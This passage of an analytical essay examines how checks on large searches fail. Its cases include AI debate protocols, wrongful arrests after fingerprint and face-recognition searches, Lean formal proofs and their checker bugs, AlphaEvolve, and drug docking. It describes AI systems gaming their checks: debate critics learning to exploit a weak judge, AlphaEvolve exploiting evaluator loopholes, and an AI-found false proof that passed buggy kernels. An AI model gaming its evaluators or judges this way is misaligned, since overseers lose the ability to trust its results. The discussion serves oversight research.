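Other recent trials have been more positive, though they again compared debate with an assigned adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 on which some of them held mistaken views. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a session with one adviser.

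*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 recruited participants on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among people who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

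The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only slightly above it. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, so the final nine-point gap between debate and one adviser could easily be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

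In the same study, debate's effect on model judges varied widely. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. It found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A very weak judge may also be unable to tell a good objection from a bad one.

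### Critics that learn to mislead

Most of these experiments used models not trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and to argue that those solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged the exchange and provided the reward. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

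When the judge saw only the solution, training led to overoptimization, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward. The difference between the peaks with and without a critic is small, but without a critic accuracy then declined. Someone with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training to avoid that decline.

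In early runs, however, the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Its critiques grew longer because the judge tended to believe long ones. In the formula above, $s$ had risen almost to $r$, so the judge's verdict was weak evidence of whether the solution was right. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict it. An opponent's objections also come from a search, and some of them will only look like good objections.

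### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting example, the opponent always knew which half contained the mistake. A real opponent might know that the total is wrong without knowing where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates between people about physics problems, where a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

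RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, illustrates the problem. It is known to be the product of two primes, but the primes are not public. A dishonest debater arguing that it has no prime factors picks some number $X$ and claims that it has no prime factor below $X$ and that it has none above $X$. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could reliably do so for every $X$ could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor.

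Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because factoring is well known to be hard. The physics arguments were more troublesome because they looked like honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, they have usually assumed several false things without knowing which ones.

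Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single wrong one ruins it. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, a sound argument always passes and one with a single wrong step passes 98% of the time, so the sound argument is only 1.02 times as likely to pass. If the conclusion could fail only when at least 100 steps were wrong, the same 20 checks would find an error in a failed argument at least 88% of the time. An argument with no errors would then be at least 8 times as likely to pass as a failed one. This is why Barnes and Christiano would trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive many flaws.

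Judges can't reject every long argument, because an honest expert may need one. The expert may have reached the answer through a shortcut they trust from experience, but a judge without that experience needs every step spelled out. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about the physics problems, the drafts had around 20 or 30 parts when they were less than half finished. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the problem as an imbalance of effort, in which an easy dishonest strategy forces the honest opponent to solve a much harder problem.

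### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to remove this imbalance by changing the rules. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, they designed debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short for an AI can be far too long to write out in steps a person could judge. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only a few of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

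In 2025 the same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which one debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, states how probable each one is. To challenge the estimator, the prover has to argue that particular estimates are too high or too low. The process then repeats on one of the smaller claims, until the debate reaches something the judge can check.

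The estimator can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. Suppose the argument has 100 necessary steps, and the estimator can tell that one is wrong but not which. It can give every step a probability of 99%. Multiplying these probabilities, as if the steps were independent, gives only a 37% chance that all of them hold, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. The prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, because it can't locate the flaw either.

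The same tactic would defeat a sound argument with 100 necessary steps, since a judge can hardly tell a step that is 99% certain from one that is 100% certain. The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates change slightly. If any 90 of the 100 steps were enough, the conclusion would still be more than 99.99% certain with each step at 99%.

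For stable arguments, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent. For other arguments, the protocol still protects against false conclusions but rejects some true ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance would do much more harm than a missed discovery. But the guarantee is a mathematical result that assumes the debaters play well. Nobody knows how many of the true claims people care about have stable arguments.

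### What an opponent's silence is worth

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people debate whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't reveal it, that is good evidence that she told the truth, because he can see the photo, could prove a lie and wants to win.

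Michael and colleagues think something similar happened in their human debates. The debaters used fewer quotations per round than single advisers did, yet judges learned more from each round. A claim presumably became more credible when a well-informed opponent had the chance to refute it and couldn't.

An opponent built from the same model as the proposer may not detect the flaw. Irving and colleagues recommend using one model for both sides so that neither is too strong for the other to refute. But both copies learned from the same data. If that data contained a common misconception, both may treat it as true, and the opponent may not object when the proposer defends it.

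A search makes this more likely. Suppose a model writes many answers and discards those in which it notices a mistake. The wrong answers that remain contain mostly mistakes the model can't see, and a second copy will probably miss them too. Let $b$ be the share of wrong answers whose flaw is invisible to the model. Suppose the opponent raises a convincing objection to 95% of the other wrong answers and to 10% of right ones. The absence of a convincing objection then has a likelihood ratio of

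$$\frac{0.9}{1-0.95(1-b)}$$

If $b$ is 10%, as it might be for random wrong answers, the ratio is 6.2. If $b$ is 70% among wrong top hits, the ratio is only 1.3. Testing the opponent on random mistakes would therefore greatly overstate how strongly its silence supports a top hit.

Most experiments can't reveal this weakness because they tell one debater to argue for the right answer and the other to argue for the wrong one. The debater opposing the wrong answer therefore starts with a strong hint that it is wrong, which nobody can give in practice. The rules can still require an opponent to object to everything, but then the judge has to distinguish objections that expose real flaws from those made up to comply.

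Longer discussion won't necessarily help. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), models that exchange arguments over several rounds give increasingly similar answers because they are reading the same discussion. Carro and colleagues found a related problem in panels of seven model judges. Discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1% when the judges were copies of one model, but raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% when they were drawn from five different models. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personas, so the benefit may not have come entirely from using different models.

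Using a different model as the opponent should reduce shared blind spots, though two models can still make many of the same mistakes. It may help more to give the opponent something the proposer didn't use, such as a source document, a way to run the program or a new measurement. The opponent can then find flaws it might miss by only reading the answer, and the judge can often check the resulting objection without trusting either side.

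## Case reports: wrong database matches that a second check confirmed

### Brandon Mayfield

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it through Interpol. On March 19, the FBI Laboratory declared that the print came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed, and all four were wrong. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, interviewed about 70 people and published its findings in 2006.

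An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven points where the print's ridges ended or split, and software searched the FBI's files for prints with a similar arrangement. The files covered more than 47 million people. They included Mayfield because police had taken his prints when he was a teenager, on a charge that was later dismissed. His left index finger came fourth on a list of 20 candidates. The true source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, wasn't in the database, so every candidate on the list was wrong.

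Green charted 15 points on which Mayfield's print seemed to agree with the one from Madrid. Ten of them also matched Daoud's finger, so they were real features of the Madrid print, and Mayfield happened to have a similar arrangement. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no earlier report of two people sharing more than eight or nine such points in sequence. But it warned that searching so many prints brings up the ones an examiner could most easily mistake for a match. If only one finger in 100 million showed such a likeness, an examiner would probably never see one in a career of ordinary comparisons, but a search of 470 million fingers would find about five on average.

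Agreement on the seven points that Green had marked for the search tested very little, because the software had picked candidates that agreed on them. At least eight of the 15 points had not been used in the search and could have supplied new evidence, but five of these matched nothing on Daoud's finger. Green had interpreted these five blurred or ambiguous places as features only after seeing Mayfield's print. He also reinterpreted five of his seven original points to fit Mayfield's print better, although his first reading of four of them had been correct. So the candidate supplied by the search changed how Green read even the details that the search had not used.

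The prints also clearly differed. The upper left part of the Madrid print didn't match Mayfield's at all, and the examiners attributed that part to a separate touch, possibly by someone else.

John Massey, a retired examiner working for the FBI on contract, verified the match knowing that Green had already made it. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, reviewed their results without a full examination, and later admitted that his high regard for both men had biased him. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither finished the comparison. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns in passing, but the formal record contained only the agreement on the match.

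Mayfield's lawyers chose the court's expert, Kenneth Moses, but from three names that the FBI Laboratory had recommended. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought his agreement significant because he had no reason to defer to FBI colleagues, and it didn't find enough evidence to blame the FBI's verification procedure for the error. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because Moses knew the FBI's conclusion too. He later said that his mind "shifted toward agreement" with it once he had found eight matching points, having never seen or read of two people who shared that many. His experience was a poor guide to the results of a search this large, though it may have been a good guide to ordinary comparisons. A blind check might also have failed, since the worst lookalikes in tests have fooled more than a quarter of the people who judged them.

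Some outside experts who reviewed the case blamed too much faith in the search software. The Inspector General's investigators disagreed, pointing out that the software had listed 20 candidates and that Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. If they are right, a search can mislead even an examiner who doesn't trust it, because it determines which prints the examiner sees.

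On April 13, Spanish police reported that their comparison of Mayfield's prints was negative. FBI examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident", without first asking the Spanish police for their reasons. By then the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. The investigators concluded that knowing this probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider, although it had no bearing on whether the prints matched.

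The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 and held him for two weeks. Meanwhile, Spanish police had found Daoud's name in documents at a building where several suspects had blown themselves up. They compared his prints with those on the bag because of the documents, not any resemblance, so an innocent man found this way would have been no more likely to match than any other innocent man. Daoud's finger also fitted the upper left part of the print, and his thumb matched a second print on the bag, which Green had already determined was not Mayfield's.

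### Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search using a still from the shop's security video had returned his photo, and a security contractor then picked him out of a photo lineup. She had seen the thief only in the video.

The contractor's choice was closer to a second reading of the search image than to an eyewitness identification, because she could know only what was in the footage. Even a poor eyewitness may remember something that a camera missed, such as a man's height or his face from another angle. If bad lighting or blur made the thief look like Williams to the software, it could have had the same effect on her.

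The case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested in 2021 for bank fraud in Maryland, shows how one search result can look like several pieces of evidence. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives also compared the photos themselves and thought the two women looked similar. Williams, who said she had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

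### Robert Dillon

Late on November 2, 2023, a man approached a girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, and police later accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure her away. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Most public information about the case comes from the lawsuit he filed with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in June 2026. Common Dreams reported that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the face search, declined to comment because of the lawsuit.

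Police searched with low-quality images taken from a computer screen showing the footage, and reportedly got a "93% match", according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification*. A similarity score measures how alike two images are. It doesn't mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man, because it doesn't account for how many other people look equally similar or whether the culprit is in the database.

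A manager at the restaurant then picked Dillon's photo from a lineup. She hadn't seen the incident, but she said the suspect was a regular customer she had seen several times. She may therefore have remembered the suspect's face quite well, but a close lookalike can mislead even a witness with a good memory.

The manager's statement that the man was a regular was more useful than her choice of photo, because a face search doesn't select people for eating at a particular restaurant. An innocent lookalike would usually not be a regular there. Dillon told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a search of licence plate readers didn't find his car near the restaurant in the days around the incident. The ACLU of Florida says police told the court about the manager's choice of photo but left out the evidence that pointed away from Dillon.

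A judge considering a warrant provides another check, but normally sees only what the police submit. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the officer who led the investigation also swore the affidavit. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports that police never obtained the restaurant's payment or mobile ordering records, which might have identified the customer. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and the prosecutor later dropped the charges.

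### What the known cases leave out

In June 2026 the ACLU of Florida reported that 15 people were known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a facial recognition search. When the count was 14, Yu and Wessler attributed at least seven of those arrests to lineups tainted by the search. In others, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of the photos.

The ACLU doesn't seem to have published a newer total, but there is at least one more case. ID Tech reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the Kentucky lawsuit that a judge allowed to proceed in November 2026, was arrested for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. He isn't among the 14 people Yu and Wessler name, and Kentucky isn't on the ACLU's June list, so the known total appears to be at least 16.

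We can't tell from these cases how often witnesses accept a wrong top hit. When a witness rejects an innocent suspect, there is usually no arrest, and nobody outside the investigation hears about it. Every wrongful arrest that depends on a lineup therefore includes a mistaken acceptance, whatever the false-accept rate. If the rate is 60%, seven such arrests could come from showing witnesses about 12 innocent people. If it is 5%, they could come from showing witnesses 140.

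There is also no count of correct matches or undiscovered errors. At least four of the 14 people lived far from the crime. Another, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect. It would have been much harder for an innocent lookalike to prove the match wrong if they had the right build, lived nearby and were home alone at the time of the crime. So the known cases probably overrepresent errors that basic police work could have caught. Mayfield was also lucky that the Spanish police found Daoud and already had his fingerprints on file.

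Ken Smith, one of the outside experts on the Mayfield case, spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about certified fingerprint examiners. He told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications and that all but one had begun with a computer search. This suggests that computer searches make errors more likely, but how strongly depends on what share of correct identifications began with a search. If nearly all did, nearly all the errors would come from searches even if identifications that began with a search were no more likely to be wrong than others.

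Most of the information about the face recognition cases comes from the ACLU, which sued on behalf of both Robert Williams and Dillon and opposes police use of the technology. That is no reason to doubt that the arrests were mistaken, but the details of Dillon's case remain allegations until a court has tested them. The Mayfield investigation was more thorough and had access to FBI records, but Massey declined to be interviewed, and FBI rules at the time didn't require examiners to write down the differences they had noticed.

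### The police case for leads

Police departments often say that a match is only a lead. Osorio is suing a detective whose department had such a policy, according to the complaint. The New York report naming Trevis Williams carried a similar warning.

There is a good argument for using leads that are often wrong. If a search of 12 million photos finds a suspect with a 10% chance of being guilty, he is more than a million times as likely to be guilty as a person picked at random from the database. Police can then check phone or work records, which may quickly clear him or strengthen the case. Without the search, they might have no suspect. Supporters of the technology called Robert Williams's arrest an isolated mistake, according to Yu and Wessler. Even the 16 known cases are few compared with the nearly 60,000 searches that untrained federal users ran.

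This argument justifies the search, but it depends on what the police do next. A policy that forbids arrests based on a match alone can still allow an arrest based on a match plus a lineup, and a lineup looks like separate evidence. But in the cases of Robert Williams and Dillon, the additional evidence police obtained was mostly another judgment about the same resemblance.

### New rules in Detroit and Indiana

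The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* describes two requirements in the city's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams. Before holding a lineup, police must have "independent and reliable evidence" linking the suspect to the crime, in addition to the face match. Before requesting an arrest warrant, a detective must document investigative steps that establish probable cause without relying on the match or the lineup. Two supervisors must then approve the request.

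Indiana's one-sentence law, *Use of facial recognition technology* (Indiana Code section 35-33-4.5-8, 2025), bars police who identify a suspect through face recognition from holding a lineup unless "other evidence" supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime. The law doesn't require this evidence to be independent or reliable, so an officer's opinion that the matched photos look alike could arguably qualify. It also doesn't mention warrants.

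A rule that asks only for more evidence after a face match may accomplish little, because some kinds of evidence add much less than others. Suppose a match has a 10% chance of being right, and a witness's choice in a lineup has a likelihood ratio of 2.9, as in the experiment with lookalikes. Together they give a 24% chance of guilt. Adding an officer's comparison with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 raises this to 34%, assuming that the officer and the witness make unrelated errors. If the police instead added phone data that is 20 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, the chance would rise from 24% to 87%. All of these figures except the 2.9 are invented for illustration.

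Detroit also regulates the search and the lineup. Analysts must record how many other photos of the suspect were in the database but did not come up as possible leads. This is a sensible test because a lookalike may resemble the culprit in just one photo. A similar test might have helped in the Mayfield case, where a supposedly persuasive detail appeared in only one of his recorded prints and was missing from another made the same day. In the lineup, police can't use the photo that the search returned, and they must show photos one at a time so that witnesses don't just pick the closest of several faces. Neither precaution solves the problem if the suspect really does look like the culprit.

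According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), after the Mayfield case the FBI required examiners to finish and document their analysis of a crime scene print before looking at any candidate, and its laboratory adopted procedures for blind verification. These rules make it less likely that seeing a candidate will change how an examiner reads the evidence, but they don't reduce the similarity between the crime scene print and a lookalike from someone else.

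No one seems to have published a measurement of whether the Detroit or Indiana rules have reduced wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler's list includes three arrests by Detroit police between 2019 and 2023 and none after the settlement. But even at the earlier rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance of no arrests for almost two years. New cases can also take years to emerge, as Kimberlee Williams's did.

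The settlement also requires Detroit police to audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. They have to tell prosecutors about any case in which the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup. Publishing the number of these cases and their outcomes would supply part of the missing denominator for an error rate. The rate would still be unreliable, because dropped charges don't prove that a suspect was innocent and a conviction may depend on the same mistaken identification.

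## Large searches in use with exact, partial and laboratory checks

The lineups in those wrongful arrests mostly tested the same resemblance that the search had selected for. Other large searches end in a check that is much less likely to accept a wrong candidate. A check that never accepts a wrong candidate stays reliable however many candidates the search covers. A full DNA profile comes close to this ideal, while a learned reward model falls far short.

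### Proofs that a computer checks

A *formal proof* spells out a mathematical argument in enough detail for a computer to check every step against the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular system for this among mathematicians. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks the proof, and a shared library called Mathlib supplies nearly 300,000 theorems to build on. It took people around 20 work-years to produce the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres. In 2026 an AI system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

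On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files. Separately, nanoda, a kernel that another programmer wrote independently, accepted the 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the result depends on. On November 25, researchers at Anthropic posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

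These checks are equally reliable whether Claude succeeded on its first attempt or after millions of failures, because a correct kernel rejects every argument with a gap. The number of attempts would matter if people were checking written proofs, since a long enough search would eventually produce an argument with a gap that they miss.

The check works even if nobody understands the proof. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's draft explanation was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove, although the formal proof has no such gaps.

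### Whether the theorem says what people think it says

A kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to check that the statement means what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. This version is false because it allows all three numbers to be zero. Nobody could prove it, but other mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. A search that may vary the statement as well as the proof will tend to find those mistakes.

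Claude could not choose the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version exactly.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader told that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

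Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence against mistakes such as leaving a group off the list, which would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. It does not protect against a mistake that makes the theorem too easy to prove.

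Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* deliberately omits one generalization because an obvious-looking formal statement of it would treat some points as zeros when they aren't. Mathlib defines the function involved by a series, and Lean gives the series the value zero wherever it doesn't converge absolutely. An AI system searching for a disproof of that statement could presumably find one quickly, and every kernel would correctly accept it.

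A valid formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. An AI system that translates a flawed argument can change it until Lean accepts the result. The theorem is then proved, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof still has to check that step.

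### Assumptions and missing steps

An *axiom* is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Anyone who adds the desired conclusion as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone who had earlier claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis admitted rushing out a first version that was more like a sketch, then announced a new version with all axioms and placeholders removed.

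A Lean command lists the axioms behind a theorem, and Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) note in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that if either Lean's logic or ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets is free of contradictions, so is the other. Trusting Lean's logic is therefore about as safe as trusting that set theory.

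In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven tiny Lean files, most of which seemed to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All seven built successfully. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the file with a kernel exposed another. The remaining three tricks changed the meaning of a definition or a type, and only a person who read the definitions could catch them. Rechecking with a second or third kernel would not help, because each would correctly check the same misleading statement.

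### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a procedure of halving and tripling always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the checker nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after getting the kernel bug report, and nanoda's bug had been fixed the week before.

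Two checkers with unrelated errors will rarely accept the same wrong proof, but a large search can find one that both accept. If each checker accepted one wrong proof in a million, both would accept one in a trillion. A search through a trillion wrong proofs would still find one on average, and a search that used knowledge of the bugs would need far fewer attempts. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

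Copied code is a more ordinary source of shared error. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported that part of the code from the kernel.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted the value of separate checkers, knowing of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, a separate checker, caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from a proof that anyone had relied on, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first misses.

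A bug outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a fault in Lean's handling of text to make a short, nonsensical proof appear with a tick beside it. The fault affected versions up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used to compile Alpöge's files. This is a good reason to export a proof and run separate checkers on the exported copy, as Sutherland and others did.

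Lean now comes with a kernel called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming the underlying set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) cautions in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler used to build it could still contain a bug, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. Because Claude both wrote con-leche, under close human supervision, and found the Riemann proof, it is reassuring that the official kernel and nanoda, which have different origins, also accepted the proof.

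The developer who supervised that work has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to exploit bugs in several different kernels at once, so a checker bug is a very unlikely explanation for its acceptance.

### Programs that pass their tests

Most software gets a weaker check, in which tests run the program on a limited number of inputs. A wrong program can pass if it fails only on other inputs. In Iyengar's study, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the fixed tests.

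A larger search can make passing programs less reliable even if the tests stay the same. In a hypothetical set of programming problems, half are easy and half are hard. On an easy problem, 50% of the programs a model writes are right and 1% are wrong but pass the tests. On a hard one, only 0.1% are right and 1% are wrong but pass. The search stops at the first program that passes.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Easy problems with a passing program | Hard problems with a passing program | Passing programs that are right |
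|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 54% |

The longer search solves slightly more problems, but it also returns a wrong program for most of the hard ones, where the shorter search would usually have returned nothing. A user who sees only that every program passed its tests can't tell which ones are correct.

Formal proof can cover every possible input, but only for the properties someone has specified. *Lean* (2026), a talk by de Moura, describes how an AI system translated the compression library zlib into Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved the code correct. In *who watches the watchers*, the programmer kirancodes then searched for failures with AFL, a tool that feeds a program many altered inputs. The search exposed two bugs in code the proof did not cover. One was in the part that reads archive files, which used a size written in the file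 without checking it. The other was in Lean's own supporting code, and a ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger it.

Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports the opposite experience, in which formal verification of the company's blockchain software exposed bugs that a review by Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. The two accounts are compatible because a proof is very strong evidence about what it covers, while a search for failures is most useful for everything else.

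### Numerical scores with loopholes

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects by repeatedly rewriting computer programs. A language model proposes changes to the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most and improved on several.

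They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks only 1,000 points. A function that is negative only between those points will pass. A random function would rarely have this property, but a search gets a higher score for finding one that does.

The clearest example came from the first problem they tried, which asks how large the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself can be. They let AlphaEvolve suggest any function and estimated the overlap numerically. It always produced a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation and got "impossibly high scores". Mathematicians had already proved that the answer is at most 0.411, so any higher score had to be wrong. But the best known example reached only about 0.37, so a false score of 0.40 would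 have looked like a discovery.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to step functions with steps of a fixed width, as they did in related problems. A computer can calculate the overlap of such functions exactly, which closes the loophole. The restriction may exclude some good functions, but any improvement the search finds will be real.

Another solution is to search with a fast, approximate score and check the winner with an exact one. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, to search for a better bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. The researchers then converted the best solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything, replacing each logarithm with a fraction that erred on the safe side. A solution that had benefited from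 rounding errors would have failed the recalculation.

A score can be calculated exactly and still measure the wrong thing. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes mathematicians responsible for designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". The same problem arises in Lean when a theorem is misstated, because Lean can verify the proof but not whether the statement is the intended one.

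### Drug candidates that fool the scoring program

Chemists looking for a new drug often start with a *docking* program, which fits a computer model of each molecule into a model of the target protein and estimates how strongly the two would bind. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number of molecules listed for sale at close to 100 billion. Researchers typically look only at the top 0.01% or 0.001% of a docking screen, or even less, but 0.001% of the full list would still be about a million molecules.

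*Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods*, a 2024 review, reports that the best docking scores improve roughly with the logarithm of the library's size. It also warns that larger libraries are more likely to contain *artifacts*, molecules that score well because of a weakness in the program. A familiar example is a big molecule, which can score well simply by touching the protein in many places. *Scoring functions and enrichment*, a 2007 study of about 3,600 compounds, found that adjusting the scores reduced the number of heavy molecules among the hits.

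Even very rare artifacts can take most of the top ranks in a large library. Suppose that one molecule in 10 million is an artifact that outscores every genuine binder, and that a laboratory tests the 100 top-scoring molecules. A library of one million molecules will probably contain no artifacts, but a library of 10 billion will contain about 1,000, so all 100 molecules tested would be artifacts.

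In practice, this doesn't seem to have happened. The ChemSTEP paper cites several screens, including direct comparisons of smaller and larger libraries, which suggest that laboratory hit rates and potencies improve as libraries grow. A larger library also contains more genuine binders, and researchers can filter out known kinds of artifacts before choosing what to test. The hit rates therefore reflect the filtering as well as the docking score, and don't guarantee that the next hundredfold increase will help as much.

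A laboratory test, or *assay*, exposes artifacts because it measures whether a real molecule binds to a real protein, which errors in the docking program's estimate don't affect. Assays have their own errors, though. If large, greasy molecules tended both to score too well in docking and to produce false signals in an assay, the two checks would tend to be wrong about the same molecules, and a second assay of a different kind would be worth the cost.

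### Proteins designed by GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported a search that ended in this kind of check. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

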